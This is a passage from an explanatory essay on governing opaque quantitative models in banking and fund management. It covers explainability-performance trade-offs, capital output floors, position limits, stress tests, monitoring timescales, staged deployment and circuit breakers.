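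The paper argues that regulators should openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. They could first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones across a range of scenarios. They could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, a bank might have to repeat its stability tests often, monitor the outputs, keep people involved and be ready to stop using the model quickly. This is the paper's own proposal for banks and insurers, not a rule.

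Lenders could sometimes meet that standard, because they have enough loans to measure a difference in accuracy. Funds rarely could, because their returns are too noisy.

For capital, the paper suggests an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the amount it must hold. If the standard formula gives $100 million, the bank's model gives $60 million and the floor is 80% of the standard figure, the bank must hold $80 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to understand it, but in this example the bank loses half the saving even if its model is good.

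### A fund trading its own strategy

None of these requirements covers the hypothetical fund's share-scoring model, because the fund isn't a bank and doesn't decide who gets credit. The fund can therefore require an explanation only when doing so prevents bigger losses than it causes. A trading desk inside a large American bank would fall under the model-risk guidance, however, and securities law has its own rules for funds.

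Good average results can justify a trade nobody understands, because the investors who lose on the fund's bad trades also profit from its good ones. A lender can't reason this way about applicants, because someone it wrongly refuses gains nothing from its accuracy about everyone else and never agreed to bear the risk of its mistakes. The fund's investors did agree to that risk, although Lueck would say he still owes them an account of what he did with their money.

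### Limits, tests and monitoring

A fund that doesn't require explanations can protect itself in other ways, most simply with position limits. Suppose it has 100 positions and caps each at 1% of its capital. If a share it has sold short doubles in price, it loses 1%. But if 60 of the positions depend on the same thing and each loses 10%, the fund loses 6% even though every position is within its limit. It can also set limits for each industry, but an opaque model's bets may have something in common that doesn't match any industry. An explanation that traced all 60 positions to one input could reveal the shared risk beforehand.

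Stress tests show how a model would behave in unusual conditions, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. They can be run on opaque models, but they reveal only the failures someone thinks to look for. Nagel knew to test the 12,000-feature strategy on altered returns because he had already worked out that it followed momentum.

Live monitoring is slow if it looks only at profits. Suppose a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses all its skill. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need:

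years = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 1)² ≈ 6

A lender gets clearer evidence than a fund does, but may wait a year or more for it. If its model predicts that 5% of 10,000 loans will default and 6% do, the gap is more than four times its standard error. Lenders and funds can both find some faults much sooner by monitoring the inputs. A missed stock split, for example, shows up the same morning. But if the inputs have changed for a real reason, such as a new kind of borrower, the lender can't tell from monitoring whether the model will handle them properly. To find out, it has to know how the model uses them or wait for the defaults.

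In a staged deployment, a firm starts by using a model on a small scale, as Man Group did when it finally let its unexplained system trade. If a fund gives a new model 1% of its capital and the model loses a fifth of that, the fund loses 0.2% of its total capital. A year of trading at that size reveals little about the model's skill but quite a lot about faulty data and botched orders. It may understate trading costs, because larger orders move prices more. A lender can try a model on a few applicants, but it can't take back the loans if the model turns out to be bad. The American guidance similarly suggests that banks limit a model's use or watch it more closely if they urgently need it before they have finished validating it.

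A circuit breaker stops a model automatically, for instance when the fund loses 3% in a day. Someone then has to decide whether to restart the model. If the cause was bad data, the fund should fix the data and resume. If other funds are dumping the same shares, as in August 2007, selling may be the worst thing to do. If the strategy has stopped working, the fund should close its positions. The loss looks the same in all three cases, so the fund now needs an explanation, even if it never asked for one before. If it saves each day's inputs, scores and model version, its staff can recalculate the morning's scores with one input changed and see which trades disappear.
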